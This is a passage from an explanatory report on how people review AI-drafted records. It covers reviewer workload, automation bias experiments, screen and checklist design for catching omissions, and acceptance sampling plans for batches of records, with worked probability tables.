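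By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask to represent a wider class of patients by October 29, 2026, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. It is therefore still undecided whether the doctors' sign-off counted as a review (a later section covers the legal tests).

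Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, has described similar pressure in a different part of the company, where doctors decide whether to approve care in advance. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports Day's account of finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. One file listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Day said her managers told her to work faster, and that denying requests was the way to "hit your numbers". This is one employee's account of a dispute with her employer, but it fits the problem with output targets, because a reviewer who stops to correct such a file falls behind one who doesn't.

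### Whether staff keep the time that software saves

Software that drafts records should free up time, some of which could go to checking the drafts. *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines this among social workers. It draws on 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used AI transcription tools.

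Every council made social workers responsible for checking the drafts, but nobody had defined what checking involved. Some staff spent an hour on it, according to the summary by CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on care law. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, researcher Oliver Bruff describes others who spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. The most careful staff checked line by line and saved no time.

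One social worker found that the tool had invented signs of suicidal thoughts, and removed them before filing the record. Bruff said none of the interviewees thought they had let errors through, but some had seen errors in colleagues' records, so social workers can't all be catching every error. The study is too small to show how often errors get through, and most of the councils didn't know either, because their evaluations concentrated on time saved.

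Some managers already planned to use the time saved by the AI tool for something other than checking. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. A social worker told the researchers that team discussions were about how much time the tool had saved, "rather than a quality aspect". Most of the social workers interviewed felt that they could decide how to use the time so far, but one team leader warned that service targets could later take it away. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's directors, argues that employers should protect the time for reviewing instead of treating it as an efficiency gain.

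Employers can choose not to fill the time a tool saves with more cases. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that members of a pilot team there each saved up to nine hours a week on administration. He refused to treat this as a cost saving, though he knew of areas that had used the time to give social workers more cases. Even without new cases, staff may have no spare time for checking. Before the council adopted the tool, its children and families staff were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for, so a similar saving there might only end the unpaid overtime.

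The best measurements of saved time come from medicine. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health centres. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and saw about one more patient a week.

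Extra visits probably do not use up all the saved time. A doctor with 24 scheduled hours a week would spend about 40 fewer minutes in the record system, and half an extra visit would take 15 of those minutes if a full visit lasts 30. None of the five centres required doctors to see more patients in return for a scribe.

It is not known how doctors use the rest of the time saved. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have moved some of it to other work, including checking notes for accuracy, but did not measure this. Clinicians with a scribe still spent more than two and a half hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours. That is enough time to check notes properly, but the time logs do not separate comparing a note with the transcript from polishing its wording. At four of the five centres, the clinicians had chosen to use a scribe, and the estimates are most reliable for the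 first five months. A hospital that has to justify the cost of the software may ask for more visits later, when doctors are growing used to accepting its drafts.

### Minimum times, caps, protected hours and lower volume

A minimum time per record would rule out approvals in 1.2 seconds, but reviewers can easily get round it by opening a record, answering some email and coming back to click the button. Minimum times work better as a warning sign. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word note takes over a minute and a half to read, so if a reviewer repeatedly approves such notes after 20 seconds, it is worth talking to them. Slower approvals could still be careless. Removing the button that approves 50 records at once is simpler and probably more useful.

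A daily cap prevents overload, provided somebody has decided what happens to the remaining records. If the cap is 93 and 200 records arrive in a day, the organisation has to hire more reviewers, delay records or mark them as unreviewed. If it does none of these, reviewers will finish the work unofficially.

Protected hours for checking suit doctors and social workers, for whom checking is a small part of the job. A doctor with 16 notes a day, at 4.5 minutes each, needs 72 minutes to check them. If the schedule has no room for that, the doctor checks them in the evening or spends less time on them. But people may not use protected time well, and managers find it the easiest thing to cancel in a busy week.

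Of these remedies, only lowering the volume gives each record more time without adding staff. An organisation can stop producing records that nobody uses. It can also move some records from full review to sampling or review by exception, but records that nobody reads should not carry a reviewer's signature.

Giving reviewers time to check records works better when managers stop judging them on output alone. A scorecard could show how many records each reviewer checked, alongside the errors a second reader found in a random sample of those records. This would at least make fast approval look less impressive.

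The United States has combined several of these measures in its rules for cervical cancer screening. Screeners look through a microscope for a few abnormal cells on slides that are mostly normal. The work is tedious and there is rarely anything to find, as with checking good drafts. In 1987 *The Wall Street Journal* exposed laboratories that overworked their screeners and paid some of them by the slide. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year.

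Under the resulting federal rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Anyone who examines 100 must spread them over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide, and the limit is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for fewer than eight hours. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.

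Before reporting results, laboratories must also re-screen at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. Re-screening corrects few errors directly. If a laboratory examines 10,000 slides and its screeners miss 30 of the 300 that are abnormal, a random tenth of the negatives will contain about three of those 30. Re-screening is more useful for helping supervisors see which screeners are becoming less accurate, although that can take a long time with so few misses in the sample.

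When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-read all the negative slides it still has from that patient's previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects the patient's current care, it must tell the doctor and issue a corrected report. The diagnosis shows which slides are most likely to contain a miss, and the laboratory can re-read them because it kept them. A clinic that deletes its recordings after 30 days could not check its older notes this way.

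Computer-assisted screening has since raised the number of slides a screener may legally review in a day. One common system picks out 22 areas of a slide for the screener to examine. Regulators count a slide as half if the screener looks only at those areas, so the legal maximum can reach 200 slides a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. In a small study, *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day using the ThinPrep imaging system leads to significant reductions in screening accuracy* (2010), Elsheikh and colleagues found that screeners who went faster with the computer's help missed more. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such systems average fewer than 70 slides per screener a day.

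## Arranging a single review so that errors can be seen

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have enough time. A doctor can read a draft note twice, find that it makes sense, and sign it without noticing that an allergy is missing. What the doctor notices also depends on how the software presents the draft and how much work it takes to disagree with it.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a machine's output, and also to assume that nothing is wrong when the machine flags nothing. It affects even careful people who know the software can make mistakes.

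A doctor who reads the software's draft before thinking back over the visit starts from that account and adjusts it, usually too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers staged the suggestions, so the size of the drop may not be the same with a real product.

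Fluent writing hides the gaps in a note, which probably adds to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, fluent text strengthens automation bias, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly.

Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing, which gives reviewers a reason to ignore mild doubts. Approving a note takes one click, whereas rejecting a statement may mean searching the transcript, typing a replacement and perhaps explaining the change.

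Finally, a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one. A wrong dose is on the screen, where it may look odd. To spot a missing allergy, the reviewer has to know from memory or the source material that it belongs in the record.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two ways reviewers can go wrong. In a commission error, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the software did not prompt them. An omission error is a failure by the reviewer, not a gap in the record, though a gap can easily lead to one.

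*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports a simulation in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine patients, with correct software alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In simple cases, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with no alerts. They missed 33.3% more with incorrect alerts, presumably because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. About two-thirds of the students also accepted a false alert.

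Commission errors happen in real clinics too. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

### Experiments with known errors

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment here, tested whether the effort of correcting an error discourages people from reporting it. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and marked a suggested value for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions, and they scored the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong.

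Half the participants only had to mark wrong values, while the other half also had to type the correct ones. The second group missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the first group. The extra typing seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Some participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect also made little difference. Ten tables may be too few for trust in a system to grow or decline.

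Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that could explain the result.

The kind of error made the largest difference to how often participants caught it. Beck and colleagues report that they caught 82% of mistyped values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules on which emissions count. A better screen would probably do little to help with these errors, which call for a reviewer who knows the subject.

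Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals treat a mistake differently when they think an AI made it (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*). They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The grade was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and the others saw work that deserved a 2. A list beside the work marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right grade was easy to calculate.

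When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Even the adjusted effect is small compared with the total error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, and the average teacher corrected only about half of that error, regardless of who had supposedly given the grade. Some of the remaining error may come from anchoring and some from teachers' own views on partial credit. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group graded without a suggestion.

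The teachers rated the AI as less competent and less fair than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it graded harshly. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This seems to conflict with the result for sceptics in the emissions experiment. But the AI label had a clearer effect on teachers who were confident with technology than on others, although the difference between the groups is uncertain. The two experiments give some reason not to staff a review entirely with enthusiasts, but they don't suggest that telling reviewers to be suspicious would be enough.

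Most clinical records are prose, unlike grades and emissions figures, which are single values. The 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used material closer to these records. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelt a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

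In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, and only one corrected every error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A log of edits would show those physicians as having reviewed the message.

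All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The simulation may also overstate how often doctors rely on drafts, because Biro's physicians had to deal with every one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts they were offered and nearly always needed to edit them.

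*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York with the summaries physicians had written at the time. Ten junior doctors edited both kinds without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

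Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, giving 200 ratings. They judged that the physician-written version had fewer false statements in 26% of ratings and the AI version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. So the AI text needed less editing but ended up with somewhat more errors. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete.

Automation bias is one possible explanation. The editors did not know who had written each summary, so any bias would have come from the text itself, unless they recognised the AI's style. But the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with, since Small and colleagues had the senior doctors compare only the edited versions. The software used models from 2023 that had to work from summaries of summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models can read much longer records and do not need this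 workaround.

### When review removed most of the errors

Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. If doctors achieved that reduction by reading drafts before signing them, there would be much less to worry about.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. The researchers carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared their transcript with three versions of the note. A professional transcriptionist, whom O'Kane and colleagues do not mention, worked on each note after the software drafted it and before the physician signed it.

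| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

If nobody introduced new errors, the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors and the physicians removed about half of the rest. We can't conclude from this that physicians are worse at checking, because the errors that reached them were ones a professional had already missed. The transcriptionists also worked under good conditions, since editing was their job and they had the recording, while the physicians typically signed about a day after the edited note came back. A clinic that sends AI drafts straight to its doctors skips the stage that removed most of the significant errors.

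The errors were also easier to see than those in a modern scribe's note. The software turned "serial" into "cereal" and "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", whereas a language model's errors are more likely to make sense. Even in this study, some omissions went unnoticed. One physician dictated a painkiller to be taken every four hours as needed, and all three versions left out "as needed".

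### Forming a view before reading the draft

The most direct way to weaken an anchor is to have reviewers commit to a view before seeing the draft. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first of two experiments, 150 people read witness statements in three cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the evidence. Some participants saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgment, and others saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

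Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first, though it still influenced them. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. The most accurate group made one estimate before seeing an algorithm's estimate and another afterward.

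Organisations usually show reviewers the machine's answer without first asking them to record their own. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official presses one button to confirm the rating or another to change it. Officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove that officials approve ratings without checking them, because the first figure covers all ratings and a high-risk rating does not mean a prisoner is certain to reoffend. But when officials never record their own estimates, there is no evidence that they made any.

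These experiments asked for a single judgment, but a clinic note contains dozens of facts, and a doctor who wrote them all down before reading the draft would be writing the whole note. It is more practical to write down only the points that would do the most harm if they were wrong or missing, such as new symptoms and changes to medication. The method suits an insurance examiner better, because the examiner can read the file and decide whether to pay before seeing that the software proposed a denial. This takes longer than confirming a proposal, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

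### Links and checklists

After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker to link each fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from. Abridge similarly links phrases to the transcript. With a link, a reviewer can check a doubtful statement in seconds instead of searching for the passage, so there is less reason to let the doubt go. Small and colleagues do not report testing whether the links help doctors find more errors. The hospital was planning a randomised trial of the summary tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

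Linking statements in the note to their source will probably help only modestly, because reviewers have to suspect a statement before they click on its link, and a plausible wrong dose may not arouse suspicion. The link should also lead to the recording where possible, because the transcript may contain the same error as the note.

Links also don't help reviewers find omissions, since a missing sentence has no link. To help with these, the software could show the reviewer which passages of the transcript no sentence in the note draws on. Many of these passages would be small talk, so the list would need some filtering, and the filter could remove an important remark.

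A checklist makes omissions easier to see. If the screen has a line for allergies and the draft doesn't mention them, the reviewer sees an empty line instead of a paragraph that reads as if it were complete. Anderson and colleagues used a prepared list of facts to find what scribes had left out, and Fox and colleagues found that the models they tested detected omissions better when working through a list. Neither result shows how well a busy doctor would use a checklist.

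In the teachers' experiment, a list that marked every answer did not bring their grades to the fair value. Reviewers can likewise have a list in front of them and still start from the suggestion. Making them enter something, such as the current dose, is probably better than letting them tick a box marked "medication checked". The software should not fill in the list from its own draft, because the reviewer would then be comparing the draft with itself. It also has to distinguish a blank from "none", because "no known allergies" is a clinical statement, unlike an empty line.

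The list should be short and based on the organisation's own pilot. Allergies and medication belong on most clinical lists, because errors there are common and can do serious harm. A registry might list the three fields its researchers use most. If the list grows to 25 items, reviewers will stop reading it.

### Buttons and warning marks

The emissions experiment suggests that rejecting a statement should be as easy as accepting it. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether values are correct and another fix the ones flagged as wrong, so that reviewers don't make extra work for themselves by flagging an error.

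Easier flagging can also produce more false alarms, which matter more in practice than they did in the experiment, where over half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 records contain an error, and that easier flagging raises both the catch rate and the rate of false flags by ten percentage points. Reviewers would find five more errors and flag 95 more sound records. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions, but it wouldn't be for delivery logs.

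A doctor cannot delegate every correction, because often only the doctor knows what happened at the visit. The screen can still let the doctor flag a line with one click and fix it after reading the rest, as long as nobody can use the note before then. It also helps to let the doctor edit the text directly and to remove any menu that requires a reason for each change.

Software can also mark low-confidence words, but the dictation study shows that marks alone are not enough. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous string of question marks and underscores for the physician to replace. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. The software could have prevented this by blocking the signature until the physician had dealt with each mark.

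Marks can also make the unmarked text look safe, much as the absence of an alert seems to have reassured the medical students. The prescribing experiment allows a rough estimate of when marking does more good than harm. In simple cases, missed errors fell by 38.3% with correct alerts and rose by 33.3% with incorrect ones. If marks had the same effects and covered a share *c* of the errors, the benefit would equal the harm when

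38.3 × *c* = 33.3 × (1 − *c*),

which gives *c* ≈ 0.47. With the figures for complex cases, 39.2% and 26.7%, the break-even share is about 0.41. The better omission checker tested by Fox and colleagues, at 36.9%, falls short of both. Prescribing alerts and marks in a note are different things, and people may rely less on marks that they know to be patchy, so the threshold is only a guide. But an organisation should not assume that a weak warning system is better than none.

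### One note on two screens

Suppose a woman comes to a clinic about her knee and mentions, on her way out, that she gets breathless on the stairs. The doctor notices that her ankle is swollen but does not say so. They discuss raising the dose of her blood pressure tablet from 5 mg to 10 mg and decide against it. She names a drug she is allergic to, but the microphone picks up only part of the name.

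The draft describes the knee well. It leaves out the breathlessness and the ankle, gives the dose as 10 mg, and lists an allergy to penicillin, the software's best guess at the unclear word.

On the poor screen, the doctor sees the finished note above a large "Sign" button. The transcript is in another tab, and any change means opening an editor and choosing a reason from a menu. The doctor reads several tidy paragraphs about a knee. The 10 mg looks familiar because the doctor and patient did discuss it, and the penicillin allergy seems plausible because it is common. Nothing in the note reminds the doctor of the stairs or the ankle, so the doctor signs it with four faults.

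The good screen starts with two empty boxes, one for new symptoms and findings and one for changes to medication. The doctor types "breathless on stairs, ankle swollen" in the first and "none" in the second. The draft appears beside these entries only after the doctor has written them. The doctor sees that both findings are missing from the draft and adds them. The draft's 10 mg dose conflicts with "none", so the doctor clicks on it, hears the decision to stay on 5 mg, and corrects the line.

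The software has highlighted the allergy and will not accept a signature until the doctor confirms or replaces it. The recording is too unclear to settle the matter, so the doctor checks the patient's earlier records, finds nothing there, and phones her. The call is inconvenient, but it is better than leaving the next prescriber with a guess.

The good screen still depends on the doctor's attention and memory. After months of routine visits, the doctor might type "none" in both boxes without thinking (a later section covers such changes). A doctor who had forgotten the remark about the stairs could still find it in a list of unused transcript passages. But the swollen ankle was never in the recording, so no arrangement of the screen can recover it if the doctor forgets it.

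## Checking samples and deciding whether to accept a batch

When there are too many records for anyone to read in full, as with the registry in the first section, an organisation can use acceptance sampling. The method works only if the organisation knows how often it would accept a bad batch.

### From telephone parts to office records

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s for mass-produced equipment. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to keep defective lots from the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) let an inspector look up how many pieces to test and how many defects to allow.

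Bell Laboratories staff also helped build the US military's wartime sampling system. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces how this system grew into Military Standard 105, which civilian industry also adopted. The army stopped supporting the standard in 1995, but two descendants, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 internationally, remain in use. The third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is dated January 2026. The American standard still dates from 2003, and Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise it.

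These standards can reasonably be applied to records. ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the things its standard covers, and the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives billing records as an example.

### How a sampling plan works

A *batch* (a *lot* in the standards) is a group of records that software produced under the same conditions and that an organisation accepts or rejects together. The *sample size*, *n*, is the number of records reviewers read from the batch. The organisation rejects the batch if they find more than *c* faulty records, where *c* is the *acceptance number*.

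Consider a batch of 3,000 registry entries. Reviewers draw 125 at random, compare each with its source, and accept the batch if three or fewer contain an error. If a share *p* of the records is faulty, the chance of drawing exactly *d* faulty ones is close to

[*n*! ÷ (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] × *pᵈ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

The chance that the batch passes is the sum of the probabilities of finding zero, one, two and three errors. At an error rate of 1%, these are 28%, 36%, 23% and 9%, so the batch passes about 96% of the time. At 5%, it passes about 12% of the time, though a common approximation gives 13%.

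A sampling plan's *operating characteristic curve* shows the chance of accepting a batch at each possible error rate. An ideal curve would drop from 100% to zero at the highest error rate the organisation will tolerate. Real curves fall more gradually, so the organisation will reject some good batches and accept some bad ones.

The standards arrange their plans by *acceptable quality limit*, or AQL, the worst average error rate that the buyer will accept over a series of batches. *7 CFR Part 43*, a set of US agricultural regulations, describes the AQL from the producer's side, as the error rate at which a batch passes about 95% of the time. Much worse batches can also pass, so the AQL doesn't guarantee that every accepted batch is at least that good.

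When a batch fails, somebody has to do something about it. A factory can send a bad lot back to its supplier. An organisation that made its own records usually has to read the rest of the batch and correct what it finds, or fix the software and generate the records again. If reviewers read the rest and correct every error, the residual error rate, averaged over many batches of *N* records, is

average outgoing quality = *P* × *p* × (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*,

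where *P* is the chance of passing. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* derives this from the fact that accepted batches keep the errors outside the sample, while rejected ones end up with none. For the example, it gives these results.

| Error rate before review | Chance of passing | Average residual error rate | Average records read, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.9% | 233 |
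| 2% | 76% | 1.5% | 819 |
| 3% | 48% | 1.4% | 1,616 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% | 2,644 |
| 8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2,976 |

The residual error rate is highest for mediocre batches, which often pass, and lower for terrible ones, because reviewers nearly always end up reading those in full. Dodge and Romig called the peak rate the average outgoing quality limit, and here it is about 1.5%. As long as reviewers miss nothing, the average residual error rate won't exceed this limit, however bad the incoming batches are.

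The last column matters for staffing. Reviewers usually read only 125 records from a batch with a 1% error rate, but if several batches in a row had a 5% error rate, they would have to do most of the work that sampling was supposed to save.

### Choosing the numbers

A larger sample can reduce the total number of inspections. Dodge and Romig considered a buyer who wants a batch of 1,000 with 3% defects to pass no more than 10% of the time. The buyer can meet that requirement with a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, a sample of 170 and two allowed, or a sample of 325 and six allowed. If the batches usually contain 0.45% defects, the sample of 75 leads to an average of 340 inspections per batch, because it rejects more than a quarter of these good batches and every item in a rejected batch is then inspected. The sample of 170 leads to an average of 205.

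Reviewers can also draw the sample in two steps. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they read 88 records from a batch of 1,000, then accept the batch if at most one record is faulty and reject it if four or more are. If two or three are faulty, they read another 88 and accept the batch if the total is no more than four. This gives much the same protection as a single sample of 134 records with up to three faulty ones allowed. When 1% of records are faulty, reviewers read only about 106 on average, but they have more bookkeeping to do.

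Many audits take a fixed percentage of each batch, which gives very uneven protection. A 5% sample is ten records from a batch of 200 and 5,000 from a batch of 100,000. If 5% of the small batch is faulty, those ten records will all be clean about 60% of the time. Protection depends mainly on the number of records read, so 125 random records protect a batch of 100,000 nearly as well as one of 3,000.

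The organisation should choose its numbers before anyone reads the sample and stick to them. A manager who dislikes a rejection might ask for a fresh sample, but under the plan above, three tries raise the chance that a batch with 5% errors passes at least once from 12% to 33%.

### When reviewers miss errors

All these figures assume that inspection "never overlooks a defect", in Dodge and Romig's words. This may be nearly true when a gauge tests the diameter of a screw, but the previous section gives plenty of reason to doubt it when people read fluent prose.

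If reviewers catch 60% of errors and never flag a sound record, a batch with 5% errors appears to have 3%. Calculations for a sampling plan have to use this apparent rate, which is the true error rate multiplied by the catch rate. The plan then gives very different results than it would if reviewers caught every error.

| Error rate before review | Chance of passing | Average residual error rate |
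|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 94% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 81% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 48% | 3.4% |
| 8% | 14% | 3.9% |

The 5% batch now passes about half the time, and when it fails, reviewers also miss 40% of the errors in the rest of the batch. The residual error rate now keeps rising with the incoming rate instead of peaking at 1.5%, because even a fully reviewed batch keeps 40% of its errors. An organisation that quotes the outgoing limit from a published table may therefore be promising a lower error rate than its reviewers can deliver.

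A larger sample can offset the effect of missed errors on the accept-or-reject decision. Dividing 125 by the catch rate of 0.6 gives 208 records, and with three errors still allowed, a batch with a 5% error rate again passes 13% of the time. However, reviewers need more hours to read the larger sample, or their catch rate will probably fall and the sample will again be too small. A larger sample also doesn't help them find more of the errors in a rejected batch.

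False flags have the opposite effect, causing good batches to be rejected. If reviewers catch 60% of errors but also wrongly fault 2% of sound records, a good batch with 1% errors passes only about 60% of the time. A second reviewer can confirm each supposed error before it counts. This takes little work because there are only a handful, but the second reviewer will not see the errors the first one missed.

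ISO's 2026 standard includes a clause on inspection errors. Anyone applying that clause, or the simple correction above, needs an estimate of the catch rate, which has to come from a separate test (covered in the next section).

### What a clean sample can support

The simplest evidence for a claim such as "fewer than 1% of these records are faulty" is a sample with no errors. If 1% of the records were faulty, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 clean records support the claim with 95% confidence.

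If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a batch with a 1% error rate appears to have a rate of 0.6%, and they need 498 clean records. If they catch 30%, which is near the physicians' performance in the messaging experiment, they need 998. The registry in the first section accepted its entries after a clean sample of 200. It could claim an error rate below about 1.5% if its reviewers missed nothing, and below 2.5% if they caught 60% of errors.

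The rule rejects many good batches. If a batch has a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, a sample of 299 records will be error-free only 22% of the time. Even a batch with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The rule suits a one-off claim about very good records better than weekly acceptance of ordinary ones, where an acceptance number above zero wastes less effort.

### Tightened, reduced and skip-lot inspection

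A single plan doesn't use what the organisation has learned from earlier batches, so the standards combine three plans with rules for switching between them. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, ISO 2859-1 prescribes the following for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 at an AQL of 1.5%. The last two columns follow from the formula above and assume that reviewers miss nothing.

| Inspection | Sample size | Errors allowed | 1% batch passes | 5% batch passes |
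|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99.8% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 96% | 12% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99.8% | 76% |

The plan of 125 and three is therefore the tightened one. The normal plan is very lenient towards a single bad batch and relies on the switching rules to deal with a run of bad batches. Brown and Rutemiller describe these rules in Military Standard 105D. Inspectors start on the normal plan and move to the tightened one when two out of five consecutive batches fail. They return to the normal plan after five passes in a row. If they are still on tightened inspection after ten batches, they stop sampling. For records, that would mean reading every one until somebody fixes the software.

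If the software's error rate jumps to 5%, the normal plan rejects about 60% of batches, so the switch usually comes within three or four batches. By then, the batches that passed are already in the store.

Inspectors may also switch to the reduced plan after ten batches in a row pass with few defects in total. The current ISO standard replaces this test with a score that rises with each good batch and returns to zero after a poor one. The reduced plan accepts three-quarters of batches with a 5% defect rate, so it makes sense only while there is good reason to believe that such batches are rare. Organisations like the savings from reduced inspection more than the extra work of tightened inspection, but the protection depends on following the rules for both.

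ISO's 2026 edition adds *skip-lot* inspection, in which inspectors choose at random which batches to check and accept the rest unchecked. The producer and the product must both qualify first.

For records, the equivalent of a producer is one version of the software working on one kind of document, and the qualification ends when either changes. No one checks a skipped batch, so skipping is suitable only where errors would be minor and easy to correct later.

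The switching rules have a serious weakness when people do the checking, because a reviewer who stops reading finds no errors. Every batch then passes, and after ten batches the rules allow a smaller sample, just as they would if the software had improved. An organisation should therefore relax inspection only when it also has recent evidence that its reviewers still catch errors.

### Continuous sampling for an unbroken stream

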